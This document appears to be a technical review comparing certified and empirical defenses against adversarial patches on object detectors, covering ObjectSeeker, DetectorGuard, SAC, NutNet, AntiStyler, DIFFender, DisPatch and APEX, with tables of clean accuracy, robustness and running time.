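Xiang and colleagues also averaged certified recall on VOC over stricter requirements for how much of the object the box must cover. The average was 34.5% for far patches, down from 58.9%, and about 4.4% for patches over the object, down from 18.0%. Another version guarantees an overlap of one half, but only against far patches. With the detector YOLOR, it certifies 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects.

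### Clean AP and certified recall

The table gives results for YOLOR-S with k = 30 and one square patch covering 1% of the image. DetectorGuard doesn't certify the class of an object, so Xiang and colleagues also tested a version of ObjectSeeker that ignores classes when it discards boxes.

| Dataset | Defense | Clean AP | Certified, far | Certified, close | Certified, over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
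| VOC | None | 94.3 | – | – | – |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 92.9 | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker, classes ignored | 93.2 | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| COCO | None | 70.3 | – | – | – |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 69.3 | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker, classes ignored | 69.8 | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 69.6 | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

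DetectorGuard scores higher here than in its own paper despite the larger patch, probably because the detector is different and the two papers define "far" and "close" differently. It raised false alarms on 5.2% of VOC images and 2.4% of COCO images, whereas ObjectSeeker never raises an alarm.

ObjectSeeker loses 1.4 points of clean accuracy on VOC and 1.0 on COCO. The detector sometimes mistakes half a motorbike for a bicycle, and step 4 doesn't discard the duplicate because its class is different. To limit such errors, ObjectSeeker keeps boxes from masked copies only if their confidence is high, at least 0.7 for YOLOR on COCO. An attacker can still create false boxes, because a patch that makes the detector confidently report a car in any masked copy can add that car to the output.

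Certified recall for patches over the object is low partly because the patch can completely cover many objects. On COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than the patch. Larger objects are hard because a mask must hide the patch and everything to one side of it. In a square image 1,280 pixels wide, the patch is 128 pixels wide. If it is in the middle of a person 300 pixels wide, the detector has to recognize the person from a strip 86 pixels wide on one side, or from what remains above or below the patch.

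Break-even rates for these defenses are rough because they compare a loss in AP with a gain in recall. If the undefended detector misses every attacked object, the break-even rate for ObjectSeeker on COCO with classes ignored is 0.5 / (0.5 + 18.1), meaning that about 3% of images have a patch over the object. For DetectorGuard, the rate is 0.7 / (0.7 + 3.0), or about 19%.

### What 121 detector runs take

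Xiang and colleagues published times for VOC images on RTX A4000 GPUs, the same GPU model that Xiang, Wu and colleagues used for PatchCURE. The measured times are for k = 10, which needs 41 runs. The last column gives these times scaled to 121 runs.

| Image size | GPUs | Measured time, k = 10 | Estimated time, k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 pixels | 1 | 770.6 ms | 2,270 ms |
| 1,280 pixels | 8 | 117.4 ms | 350 ms |
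| 640 pixels | 8 | 39.6 ms | 120 ms |

Even the fastest setup, with eight workstation GPUs for one camera, handles about 25 frames a second. Certified recall fell only from 58.8% to 58.4% when the image shrank from 1,280 to 640 pixels, but it fell to 41.2% at 320 pixels.

Lowering k from 30 to 10 cuts the computation by two thirds and barely changes certified recall for far patches. Recall may change more for patches over the object. With 30 lines in each direction, neighboring lines are 42 pixels apart in an image 1,280 pixels wide, so at least one always falls in the 86 pixels on either side of the patch in the example above. With 10 lines they are 117 pixels apart, and that gap may contain none. Clean AP rises by less than half a point with fewer lines, because fewer masked copies leave fewer duplicates.

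DetectorGuard has the higher certified recall if computing time must stay below 20 times the detector's normal time, which corresponds to k below about 5. At k = 1, ObjectSeeker runs the detector only five times, but a patch in the center of the image touches both lines, so no mask hides it completely.

Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some frames, or using the defense on recorded video. At 640 pixels, a single A4000 would need roughly 260 ms per image at k = 10, assuming eight GPUs give the same speedup as they do at 1,280 pixels. At that speed, it could check about one frame in eight.

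### More than one patch

The standard version of ObjectSeeker assumes a single patch. To handle two patches, Xiang and colleagues combined the masks in pairs. With k = 10, the 40 masks give 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs, which would take about 30 seconds per image on one A4000 at 1,280 pixels.

The two-patch test used 200 VOC images, with each patch covering 0.5% of the image, and checked one in 2,500 possible pairs of patch positions. Clean AP stayed at 94.4, and certified recall was 51.7% for patches far from the object, 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for patches over it. The recall figures are estimates, because a proof would require checking every pair of positions.

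Zheng and colleagues found both certified defenses weaker under attack than the best empirical ones. They also say that ObjectSeeker's computing time grows exponentially with the number of patches, which is true if the defense runs every combination of masks. Many combinations are redundant, however. For example, two masks that both hide the left side leave the same pixels visible as the larger one alone. Only 530 of the 1,600 combinations leave different parts of the image visible, and running only those would reduce the time from 30 seconds to about 10. Any number of these masks leaves a rectangle visible, and ten lines in each direction define only 66 × 66 = 4,356 rectangles. The computing time therefore stops growing at four patches, at well over a minute per image.

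Crowds are a particular problem because several people may each wear a patch, and a rectangle that avoids every patch may show little of any person. *DisPatch* (2025) reports that ObjectSeeker's performance fell significantly on the INRIA pedestrian photographs, most of which contained several patches.

DetectorGuard's computing time doesn't depend on the number of patches, but its certified recall can. In a test on 50 VOC images with a hypothetical perfect detector, adding a second 32×32 patch left certified recall at 27.3% for patches far from the object but lowered it from 8.7% to 3.1% for patches over the object.

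### Certified detection in 2025 and 2026

No newer certified defense that returns boxes appears to have a published clean AP or running time. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker were the only certified methods Zheng and colleagues tested in 2025, and *AdROD* (2026), an uncertified defense for driving, still uses ObjectSeeker as a baseline.

Recent certified defenses for related tasks do not locate objects. *PatchDEMUX* certifies which kinds of object are in a COCO image, but not where they are. It keeps about 94% of the undefended model's clean AP and has a certified AP of 44.9. These scores measure only the predicted labels, so they are not comparable with ObjectSeeker's. The traffic-sign classifiers of Saxena and colleagues need a detector to find the sign first, and a patch could attack that detector.

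*AdROD* avoids most of the extra computing time by giving up a provable guarantee. One version uses earlier frames to predict where each object should be and starts its defense only when an object disappears. In a test with a stop sign, it took about 3% more time than the undefended detector until the attack began to work.

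## SAC and NutNet: finding the patch and blanking it out

SAC and NutNet run the detector once per image, while ObjectSeeker runs it 121 times. In both defenses, a small network marks the pixels that look like a patch, the system paints over them, and the detector processes the result. Neither defense has a certificate. In their developers' tests, SAC left clean AP on COCO unchanged, and NutNet lowered clean AP on pedestrian photographs by an average of 0.4 points and added about 8% to the running time. A later comparison found a much larger drop in clean accuracy for NutNet.

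### How SAC marks a patch and completes its shape

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, published at CVPR 2022, designed SAC to protect any detector without retraining it. SAC has four steps:

1. A U-Net, a network that outputs a value for every pixel, estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to a patch. SAC marks the pixels that score above 0.5.
2. Shape completion extends the marks to cover a whole square.
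3. SAC paints the covered area black.
4. The detector runs once on the masked image.

Liu and colleagues first trained the U-Net on COCO images with 100×100 patches made against the detector, leaving about 30% of the images clean so that it would learn to leave such images alone. They then trained it further on patches designed to fool the U-Net itself. This self-adversarial training accounts for most of SAC's robustness. Under an adaptive attack with a 100×100 patch, the detector scored 14.4 without a defense, 18.7 with the initially trained U-Net, 40.5 after self-adversarial training, and 44.0 with shape completion added.

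Shape completion is needed because an attacker can often make the U-Net miss part of a patch. For every possible position of a square s pixels wide, SAC counts the pixels where the square and the U-Net's marks disagree. It accepts the square if

(unmarked pixels inside the square + marked pixels outside it) / s² ≤ γ

and then blanks every pixel that lies in at least one accepted square. If the U-Net marks 7,000 of the 10,000 pixels in a 100×100 patch and 500 pixels elsewhere, the ratio for the true square is (3,000 + 500) / 10,000 = 0.35. SAC begins with γ = 0.1, finds no match, and raises γ to 0.37, at which point it covers the whole patch. On COCO it tries squares 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels wide, raises γ up to 14 times, and stops as soon as it accepts a square.

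Liu and colleagues prove that a completed mask covers the entire patch if the U-Net marks the patch accurately enough, but nothing guarantees that it will. If an attacker made the U-Net mark only a 25×25 square inside a 100×100 patch, SAC would accept that square immediately and stop, leaving more than 90% of the patch visible. Liu and colleagues noticed that adaptive patches developed more structured patterns once shape completion was added.

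### SAC's accuracy and added time

The table gives AP@0.5 for Faster R-CNN on 1,000 COCO images, with one patch at a random position in each.

| Patch size (pixels) | Undefended | SAC, ordinary attack | SAC, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 75×75 | 19.8 | 45.7 | 43.6 |
| 100×100 | 14.4 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| 125×125 | 9.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |

SAC also lost no clean accuracy on xView, a dataset of overhead images, and lost 0.1 points on COCO with the detector SSD. Adversarial training, which trains the detector on attacked images and adds no computing time after that, lowered clean AP on COCO from 49.0 to 40.2 and was far less robust than SAC.

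There is less evidence from printed patches. On 138 photographs from the APRICOT dataset, SAC reduced successful attacks from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%).

Liu and colleagues do not report SAC's inference time. *AntiStyler* (2026), a paper on a newer defense of the same kind, reports that SAC raised the time per image from 43.2 to 78.0 ms with Faster R-CNN and from 39.3 to 71.7 ms with DETR, a transformer-based detector. The added 32 to 35 ms takes up about the whole 33.3 ms frame budget before the detector starts.

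### How NutNet recognizes what doesn't belong

A U-Net that has learned what patches look like may overlook an unfamiliar one. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You*, published at CCS 2024, therefore trained NutNet on ordinary images, without any adversarial patches. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it, and it works as follows:

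1. NutNet divides a 416×416 image into 1,024 blocks of 13×13 pixels.
2. The autoencoder compresses and rebuilds each block.
3. If the average difference between a block and its reconstruction exceeds a threshold κ1, NutNet marks the block as suspicious.
4. Within suspicious blocks, it paints over the pixels that differ by more than a second threshold, κ2.
5. The detector runs once on the masked image.

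The blocks are about as tall as the smallest patches that Lin and colleagues considered effective, roughly 1/30 of the image height. A small autoencoder could easily miss a patch that takes up little of a whole image, but the same patch may fill an entire 13×13 block.

An autoencoder trained only on clean images would learn to copy any input, including patches. Lin and colleagues prevented this by pasting blocks of random noise into some training images and teaching the autoencoder to output noise for those blocks instead of copying them. They call this destructive training. The noise doesn't have to resemble real patches, and NutNet performed about as well when they drew it from a different distribution.

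### NutNet's clean AP and speed

The table gives AP@0.5 for people on the INRIA pedestrian images. The attacked columns use patches made with the method of Thys and colleagues to hide people from each detector.

| Detector | Clean, undefended | Clean, NutNet | Change | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 84.7 | 86.8 | +2.1 | 31.0 | 78.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 96.1 | 95.1 | −1.0 | 20.6 | 83.7 |
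| YOLOv4 | 95.5 | 94.8 | −0.7 | 41.7 | 82.9 |
| SSD | 85.5 | 83.6 | −1.9 | 41.2 | 74.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 96.1 | 95.6 | −0.5 | 75.8 | 84.8 |
| DETR | 85.7 | 92.4 | +6.7 | 76.9 | 82.4 |

Lin and colleagues report that NutNet lowers clean accuracy by 0.4%, which matches the average change for the five detectors other than DETR. Four of the six detectors lost between 0.5 and 1.9 points. DETR's score rose, but this probably has little to do with NutNet, since SAC and Local Gradient Smoothing raised it by about as much in the same test.

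On COCO, which has 80 kinds of object, NutNet lowered clean AP@0.5 from 38.0 to 37.7 for YOLOv2, from 51.3 to 49.4 for YOLOv3, and from 49.9 to 48.5 for YOLOv4. These figures are more relevant than the INRIA ones to a vehicle that has to recognize more than pedestrians.

For YOLOv3 on INRIA, the defense loses 1.0 point on clean images and gains 63.1 points under attack, so it breaks even when about 1.6% of images are attacked. On COCO, with a patch in the corner of the image, it loses 1.9 points and gains only 13.9, so the break-even rate rises to about 12%.

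Lin and colleagues timed the defenses on 1,000 driving images from KITTI but did not name the GPU. They reported NutNet's overhead as 8% in their summary and 8.6% in the experiment, and in one place they appear to have swapped its figure with the 5.5% for Local Gradient Smoothing. The exact percentage matters little because their timings vary by more than the overhead itself. In a separate test, YOLOv2 processed clean INRIA images at 28.5 frames a second without NutNet and 31.3 with it, although an extra processing step should not make a detector faster.

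*AntiStyler* also reports a small overhead for NutNet, 2.0 ms with Faster R-CNN and 3.5 ms with DETR. With a detector that takes 25 ms, NutNet would still fit within the 33 ms available per frame at 30 frames a second, but SAC would not.

Both defenses are much faster than ObjectSeeker, which took about 4.2 seconds per image with Faster R-CNN in the same tests. Each adds a single pass of a network much smaller than the detector. NutNet's autoencoder has about 5,000 parameters and processes the image in blocks that a GPU can handle together. SAC's U-Net has more than a million parameters and computes a value for every pixel of the full image. This probably explains most of SAC's extra time, though Zheng and colleagues measured SAC as the faster of the two.

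### False positives are the source of the clean cost

If the patch finder marks nothing on a clean image, the detector receives the original pixels and the defense does not change its output. All of the loss in clean accuracy therefore comes from false positives, ordinary pixels that the finder mistakes for a patch. Blanking them can cover a real object, remove background that helps the detector recognize one, or add a shape that looks like an object. Liu and colleagues found that SAC's black squares sometimes resembled a TV, a traffic light or a suitcase, and suggested fine-tuning the detector on images with random black blocks. Fine-tuning would give up the advantage of leaving the detector unchanged.

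NutNet's two thresholds limit false positives. Lin and colleagues tested each mask separately with YOLOv3, which scored 51.3 on clean COCO images without a defense and 49.5 with both masks. When NutNet blanked every suspicious block completely, the score fell to 43.2. When it used only the pixel threshold, the score fell to 31.4, because the autoencoder also rebuilds some ordinary pixels badly, and blanking them left the image full of small holes.

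SAC's shape completion can turn a tiny error into a large one. With the settings Liu and colleagues published, γ rises to 0.994 in the last round, when four neighboring marked pixels are enough for SAC to accept every 25×25 square that contains them. Together these squares cover 48×48 pixels. SAC's unchanged clean AP therefore suggests that the U-Net marks almost nothing on ordinary COCO images. On other kinds of images, a few stray marks could lower accuracy much more.

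False positives are not always harmful. *AntiStyler* describes clean images in which its defense blanked vegetation or brightly patterned fabric, and DETR then found objects it had missed. Such cases may explain some of the small gains in the tables, but an operator can't rely on them.

NutNet also loses less clean accuracy with larger blocks. With 26×26 blocks, YOLOv3 scored 96.1 on clean INRIA images, the same as without a defense, and 51.1 on COCO. AP under the hiding attack on INRIA was 83.5, compared with 83.7 for 13×13 blocks. With 52×52 blocks, AP under the attack dropped to 73.6 because a small patch no longer fills enough of a block to stand out. For this detector, 26×26 blocks seem better than the 13×13 blocks that Lin and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

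### What a stricter threshold costs

Lowering κ1 and κ2 makes NutNet blank more pixels, so it misses fewer patches but also covers more ordinary content. Lin and colleagues measured this with YOLOv2 on clean images, on images with a patch that hides people, and on images with a patch that the detector mistakes for a person (an appearing attack). For appearing attacks, AP measures how reliably the detector reports the fake person, so lower is better.

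| κ1 | κ2 | Clean AP | AP under hiding attack | AP for the fake person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.1 | 80.0 | 64.8 | 0.0 |
| 0.12 | 0.2 | 86.8 | 78.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 87.5 | 78.2 | 19.9 |
| 0.20 | 0.3 | 87.7 | 79.4 | 45.7 |

The strictest setting lowers clean AP by 4.7 points from the undefended detector's 84.7. The most lenient setting has the best clean AP but misses much of the fake person. The scores in the second row match those in the main experiments.

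Against hiding attacks, however, lenient thresholds raise NutNet's score. A hiding patch stops working long before NutNet has covered all of it. When Lin and colleagues blanked a random half of the pixels in such a patch, AP rose from 21.8 to 72.2. Beyond that point, blanking more pixels mostly removes parts of the person. An operator concerned only with hidden people can therefore choose lenient thresholds and lose almost no clean accuracy, while a vehicle that might brake for a phantom stop sign needs stricter ones.

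Even with perfect thresholds, blanking out a patch cannot restore what it covers. With a patch 0.4 times as tall as the diagonal of the person's box, NutNet scored 34.4. A plain gray square of the same size gave 33.4, so NutNet had removed nearly all of the patch's adversarial effect, but the detector still missed most people. Lin and colleagues also tried filling the blanked area with a generative model, which raised AP under attack by about 4 points on average but cut the speed on clean images from 31.3 to 16.0 frames a second.

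### No guarantee, and how adaptive attacks changed the results

SAC and NutNet are empirical defenses, because an attacker may be able to fool the neural network that looks for the patch. Liu and colleagues tried several ways to attack SAC as a whole and reported the strongest, which lowered AP by at most about two points more than an ordinary attack did.

Lin and colleagues added a term to the attack that rewarded patches the autoencoder could rebuild well. The patches became harder for NutNet to find but lost much of their effect on the detector. With NutNet running, the results moved a few points in both directions, and the largest loss was for YOLOv3, from 83.7 to 76.9. Changes that helped a patch fool the detector also tended to make it easier for NutNet to spot, which suggests the two goals conflict.

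This attack was probably weaker than it could have been. Lin and colleagues did not optimize the patch through the masking step, because its yes-or-no threshold gives the attacker no gradient to use. Liu and colleagues got around the same problem in SAC with a straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if the threshold passed its input on unchanged. A similar attack on NutNet might do more damage. Zheng and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defenses.

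### AntiStyler, a newer defense without training

AntiStyler, published at CVPR 2026, finds patches by reversing style transfer, a technique that repaints a picture in the style of another. It measures the style of a random-noise image with the early layers of an existing network, VGG19, then alters the input image to make its style less like the noise. Patches resemble noise more than ordinary content does, so their pixels change most. AntiStyler marks these pixels, cleans up the mask with filters and blanks the pixels that are still marked.

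False positives again had a large effect on clean accuracy. On one set of clean COCO images, undefended Faster R-CNN scored 51.6, and applying the raw mask lowered the score to 48.1. Enlarging the marked areas lowered it to 32.8, shrinking them again to remove isolated specks raised it to 49.1, and the full set of filters restored it to 51.6.

The table averages results over three sets of COCO images, one for each type of attack.

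| Defense | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, attacked | Time | DETR, clean | DETR, attacked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 20.6 | 43.2 ms | 54.4 | 31.8 | 39.3 ms |
| SAC | 48.9 | 29.9 | 78.0 ms | 54.0 | 36.9 | 71.7 ms |
| NutNet | 40.2 | 28.0 | 45.2 ms | 50.6 | 40.8 | 42.8 ms |
| AntiStyler | 48.8 | 36.3 | 92.7 ms | 54.8 | 41.9 | 85.6 ms |

With Faster R-CNN, NutNet lost 8.7 points on clean images and gained 7.4 on attacked ones, so it would raise average accuracy only if more than half of all images contained a patch. In Lin and colleagues' own test on INRIA, the same detector lost only half a point. The comparison used NutNet's published code and weights, and thresholds that suit pedestrian photographs may blank too much of a cluttered COCO scene. AntiStyler had an advantage because its developers tuned it separately for each dataset, using validation images that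 included attacked ones.

AntiStyler's main drawback is the time it adds. *AntiStyler* describes 10 to 12 frames a second as suitable for real-time use, but a camera may record 30. The defense alone adds 46 to 50 ms per image, which is longer than the roughly 33 ms between frames at that rate.

AntiStyler's effect on clean accuracy also varies with the detector. On INRIA, clean AP rose by 0.9 points for Faster R-CNN but fell by 3.2 for YOLOv4 and 3.0 for YOLO11, the newest YOLO model in the test. With YOLO11, AntiStyler also lowered AP under four of the nine attacks. Three of those four used patches made to look like natural images.

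## DIFFender and DisPatch: redrawing the image with a diffusion model

SAC and NutNet blank out a suspected patch. DIFFender and DisPatch, which are purification defenses, instead replace it with new content generated by a diffusion model, the kind of network behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In their developers' tests, DIFFender made classifiers mislabel 6 to 9% of the clean images they had labeled correctly without it. DisPatch raised the clean AP of person detectors by about a point but lowered their recall by slightly more. It takes 0.32 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU, which is almost ten times the frame budget.

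### How a diffusion model draws an image

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to photographs, from a slight amount to enough to hide the picture completely, and teaching a network to remove it. To create a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. At each step, the network estimates what the clean image looks like, and the program uses that estimate to remove some of the noise. Each step requires a full forward pass through a very large network. Stable Diffusion's has hundreds of millions of parameters, compared with about 5,000 in NutNet's autoencoder. The steps cannot run in parallel because each one starts from the result of the last.

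An inpainting model does the same for part of an image. It takes the image and a mask, and generates only the masked area to fit the surrounding pixels.

The simplest way to purify an image is to add noise to all of it and let a diffusion model remove the noise. DiffPure, an earlier defense, does this to remove faint changes spread over the whole picture. *Instant Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports that DiffPure takes about 12 minutes for a 1024×1024 image with 500 steps' worth of noise, or roughly 1.4 seconds per step. The faster method in the same paper takes 0.5 seconds, which is still 15 times the frame budget.

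DiffPure also fails against patches. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, found that moderate noise leaves the patch in place, while enough noise to destroy the patch also destroys the scene.

### DIFFender: locating the patch, then redrawing it

DIFFender, first presented at ECCV 2024, makes use of this failure. With a moderate amount of noise, the diffusion model restores the ordinary parts of an image consistently but struggles with the patch. Two denoised versions of the same image therefore differ most where the patch is. Wei and colleagues suggest that a patch looks unlike anything in the natural images the model learned from. The defense has four stages:

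1. DIFFender adds noise to the image, halfway along the model's scale from no noise to pure noise.
2. The diffusion model estimates the clean image twice, with a single step each time. One estimate uses a text prompt such as "adversarial", and the other uses an empty prompt.
3. DIFFender repeats this three times and averages the differences. Pixels above a threshold form a mask, which it smooths and enlarges slightly.
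4. An inpainting model redraws the masked area, using the full sequence of steps.

Wei and colleagues replaced the handwritten prompts with lists of numbers, which they tuned on eight attacked images without changing the diffusion model. With Inception-v3, an older convolutional classifier, this raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.4%.

The first three stages need only six single-step estimates. Since most images have no patch, Wei and colleagues propose running the fourth stage only when DIFFender detects one. They describe the saving in steps rather than seconds.

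### DIFFender's clean cost

Wei and colleagues tested DIFFender on 512 ImageNet images that the undefended classifier labels correctly, so the undefended clean accuracy is 100%. The table shows results for Inception-v3 and for Swin-S, a vision transformer. The patch attack uses the method of Brown and colleagues, adapted to each defense, with a patch covering 5% of the image. The sticker attack places ordinary-looking stickers where they mislead the classifier most.

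| Defense | Inception-v3, clean | Patch | Sticker | Swin-S, clean | Patch | Sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 0.0% | 39.8% | 100.0% | 1.6% | 51.6% |
| DiffPure | 65.2% | 10.5% | 44.9% | 74.6% | 18.4% | 62.3% |
| SAC | 92.8% | 84.2% | 41.0% | 93.6% | 92.8% | 54.9% |
| DIFFender, area blanked | 86.3% | 84.0% | 48.0% | 88.7% | 92.2% | 69.1% |
| DIFFender, area redrawn | 91.4% | 88.3% | 53.5% | 93.8% | 94.5% | 70.3% |

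DIFFender lowers clean accuracy by 8.6 points with Inception-v3 and 6.2 with Swin-S. The loss over all of ImageNet would be smaller, because the defense can't cause new errors on images the classifier already gets wrong. If a classifier is right on 80% of images and the defense causes errors on 6.2% of those, accuracy falls by about 5 points, still far more than PatchCleanser's 1.2. DIFFender's clean accuracy is about the same as SAC's, since the 1.4-point difference on Inception-v3 is only seven images.

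With Inception-v3, DIFFender breaks even against the patch attack when 8.9% of images contain a patch. Against stickers, which fool the undefended classifier less often and are harder to remove, the break-even rate is 39%.

In the row with blanked areas, the blanking made Inception-v3 wrong on 13.7% of clean images, so DIFFender marked something on at least that share. Those images would go through the slow redrawing stage unnecessarily. An operator could ignore small masks, but that would also let small patches through. With a fixed camera, a background object that triggers the redrawing once will probably trigger it on every frame.

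The loss in clean accuracy depends on the task. Neither DIFFender nor SAC lowered the clean accuracy of a face recognition model on the LFW dataset. On infrared images, however, DIFFender caused many missed detections. Wei and colleagues took 128 infrared images without patches in which YOLOv3 had detected the pedestrian. After the original DIFFender processed them, YOLOv3 missed 42.2% of the pedestrians. The diffusion model had been trained mainly on color photographs and added color content to the infrared images. After the researchers used ten images to teach it what infrared images look like and adapted the tuning, the share of missed pedestrians fell to 7.0%.

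### DisPatch: redrawing everything, then keeping part of it

DIFFender first looks for the patch and then redraws it. *DisPatch*, from September 2025, describes a defense for object detectors that reverses the order:

1. DisPatch resizes the image to 512×512 pixels and divides it into a checkerboard of 32×32 cells, each 16 pixels wide.
2. An inpainting model redraws the white cells, using the black ones as context. At the same time, it redraws the black cells from the white ones. Together the two results make a complete new image.
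3. DisPatch measures how much each pixel changed and smooths the result.
4. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the pixels into two groups, those that changed a little and those that changed a lot.
5. DisPatch replaces the second group with the redrawn pixels and keeps the original pixels everywhere else.

K-means needs no threshold and no examples of patches, but it always produces two groups. On a clean image, DisPatch replaces the group that changed most, which contains whatever the diffusion model predicted worst. DisPatch therefore alters every clean image, while SAC leaves one untouched if it marks nothing.

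The table gives results on the INRIA pedestrian images. Recall is the share of people found, averaged over a range of overlap thresholds. The attack is the method of Thys and colleagues, with a patch on every person.

| Detector | Clean AP@0.5, undefended | DisPatch | Clean recall, undefended | DisPatch | Attacked AP@0.5, undefended | DisPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 91.0 | 93.4 | 69.5 | 68.0 | 49.8 | 90.3 |
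| Faster R-CNN | 96.3 | 96.5 | 72.2 | 70.5 | 51.0 | 93.2 |
| DETR | 94.5 | 95.4 | 73.7 | 72.9 | 65.6 | 93.2 |

Clean AP rose for all three detectors. According to *DisPatch*, this is probably because the detectors and the diffusion model were all trained on COCO, so redrawing makes an INRIA photograph look more like the detectors' training images. A detector that already suits its camera may not show this gain.

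Measured by AP@0.5, DisPatch loses no accuracy on clean images, so it helps at any attack rate. Measured by recall, it loses 1.3 points on clean images and gains an average of 4.0 across three kinds of attack, so it helps only if more than about 25% of images are attacked. AP@0.5 accepts a loosely fitting box, while the recall figure also counts strict overlaps, so on clean images the detector probably finds the same people but draws their boxes less exactly.

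DisPatch has no certificate. Its developers tested it with an adaptive attack that rewarded patches for staying unchanged when the model redrew the image. These patches were weaker than the original ones. They left the undefended YOLOv3 with an AP between 76.1 and 85.7, up from 49.8, and DisPatch kept AP above 90. But the attack did not target the clustering step. Because k-means compares pixels only with one another, an attacker might add a second area, about as large as the patch, that changes even more when the model redraws it. K-means could then put the patch in the group that DisPatch leaves unchanged.

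### Time grows with the number of steps

*DisPatch* also reports time and accuracy for different numbers of denoising steps, using YOLOv3 on INRIA and one A100. The times exclude the detector.

| Steps | Time per image | Frames that arrive meanwhile (30 a second) | Clean AP@0.5 | Attacked AP@0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 s | 10 | 93.4 | 90.3 |
| 10 | 0.67 s | 20 | 92.9 | 89.6 |
| 30 | 1.95 s | 59 | 93.4 | 89.9 |
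| 50 | 3.16 s | 95 | 93.4 | 90.1 |

The time is almost exactly proportional to the number of steps, at about 63 ms per step. With the default five steps, redrawing takes 0.28 seconds and the comparison takes 0.04 seconds.

Cutting the diffusion steps from 50 to 5 makes DisPatch ten times faster without lowering its score. More steps preserve more detail, such as a person's legs, but DisPatch uses only some of the redrawn pixels. *DisPatch* suggests that a rougher redrawing may even help, because it differs more from the patch and makes the patch easier to find.

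Little more time can be saved, since even a single step would take nearly twice the frame budget on this GPU. DIFFender searches for the patch using three pairs of single-step estimates. If its network runs at a similar speed, the search takes about 190 ms, and a 50-step redrawing would add around three seconds.

Replacing the diffusion model is more promising. In a small test with YOLOv3, DisPatch used a masked autoencoder, which fills in hidden parts of an image without repeated denoising. AP@0.5 fell by 1% and recall by 2%. The paper recommends the diffusion version for work on recorded footage, such as searching for a suspect after an incident, and acknowledges that its delay is a problem for autonomous driving.

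### Small objects and fine detail

An inpainting model infers the missing part of an image from the surrounding pixels. If an object fits inside one checkerboard cell, those pixels contain no trace of it, and the model will probably fill the cell with background. The object then differs strongly from the redrawn cell, so the comparison is likely to treat it as a patch and remove it.

On a 640×480 image, each cell covers 20×15 pixels. In COCO, an object counts as small if its area is below 32×32 pixels, so most small objects span more than one cell, but the tiniest do not. On a 1920×1080 camera frame, a cell covers about 60×34 pixels, large enough to hide a distant traffic light. The redrawn areas also contain no more detail than a 512×512 image.

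Changing the size of the cells doesn't remove the problem. With a 16×16 checkerboard, whose cells are twice as wide as the default's, the model damaged a person's head and feet and a snowboard in one example, and clean AP was 0.5 to 1.5 points lower than with the default. A 64×64 checkerboard gave the model too little context and left a visible checkerboard pattern, and clean AP was 5.9 to 10.4 points lower than with the default.

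The people in INRIA images are mostly large enough to span many cells, so these tests reveal little about small objects. *DisPatch* reports how much each defense changed the image outside the patch. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the mean squared change was 0.0011 for NutNet, 0.0024 for DisPatch and 0.0066 for PAD, which finds patches with a segmentation model and blacks them out. By this measure, DisPatch changed the rest of the image about twice as much as NutNet, which runs in a few milliseconds.

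### What redrawing adds over black filling

Both DIFFender rows in the DIFFender table use the same masks, so comparing them separates the benefit of redrawing from the benefit of finding the patch. Redrawing the marked area instead of blanking it raised accuracy on clean images by 5.1 points for both classifiers. On attacked images, the gain over four attacks was between 1.2 and 5.5 points. Redrawing is thus at least as useful for repairing false positives as for repairing real patches, and it would matter less with a patch finder that produces few false positives.

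Redrawing may help more with larger patches, since filling them with black hides more of the object. With Inception-v3, DIFFender's lead over SAC was 4.1 points for patches covering 5% of the image, 9.6 points for 10% and 21.8 points for 15%. But part of this lead must come from DIFFender finding the patch more reliably, because the two defenses use different masks.

Black areas can look like objects to a detector, as they did with SAC. On APRICOT's photographs of printed patches, PAD blacked out patches that were meant to create phantom objects, and Faster R-CNN and SSD sometimes reported an object in the black area. Averaged over three detectors, untargeted patches succeeded 42.4% of the time without a defense, 33.8% with PAD and 24.8% with DisPatch. But the rate was 25.0% with NutNet, which also paints over patches, so finding the right pixels seems to matter more here than what replaces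 them.

Redrawing takes a lot of time. Even a lighter generator halved NutNet's frame rate. The generated pixels may also be wrong. If a patch covers the digits on a speed-limit sign, an inpainting model can draw a plausible number, but it can't determine the real one.

### APEX: redrawing without a diffusion model

Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, published at USENIX Security 2026, chose not to use a diffusion model for the redrawing. They argue that its repeated steps take too long and that it may invent content when the task is only to fill a known gap. Their defense, APEX, works in three stages:

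1. It runs the detector with a very low confidence threshold of 0.1, because a hiding patch usually pushes a person's score below the normal threshold but not to zero. It then searches only the areas inside these boxes.
2. In each area, it looks for pixels whose statistics don't match their surroundings and for unusual edges. A large segmentation model, SAM, outlines the regions that fit.
3. LaMa, an inpainting network that doesn't use diffusion, redraws those regions.

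When YOLOv3 faced the attack of Thys and colleagues, AP rose from 38.5 to 90.2, compared with 88.2 for PAD. The first stage is weaker on cluttered scenes. At a threshold of 0.1, YOLOv3 found 96.8% of the people in INRIA but only 80.9% of those in COCO, and APEX never examines the areas YOLOv3 misses.

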